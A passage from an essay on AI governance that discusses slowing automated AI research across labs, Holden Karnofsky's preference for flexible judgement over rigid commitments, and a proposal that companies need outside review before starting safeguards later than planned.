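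Slowing one company's models doesn't slow its competitors', so in the example a rival could still reach 32 hours at month 20. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research across the industry. In September the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). That is easier than building a way for rivals to check that everyone has slowed down. Those checks are also a safeguard that takes time to build, and governments could start too late, just as a company could. In his comment on *Pacing the Frontier*, John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he would like labs to start designing the mechanisms before the government gets involved.

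Karnofsky argues for flexible judgement over rigid promises, which he thinks help only if their writers foresee the future well enough to choose the right ones. Otherwise, he says, they divert people from more useful work. In his experience, a public goal works best when it is ambitious but achievable. Anthropic's goal of resisting jailbreaks brought many teams together, but its more distant security goals seemed too far out of reach to give people much direction.

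The example supports part of this argument, because its rule depends on two guesses, the 12-month lead time and the 32-hour danger level. If the safeguard took 18 months, starting at 3.2 hours would make it almost five months late. A company that learns this should be free to change the rule. But the people who make that judgement may also want to release the model. A company could therefore remain free to choose its safeguards and to start work on them earlier than planned, but need an outside reviewer's agreement, with published reasons, before starting later.
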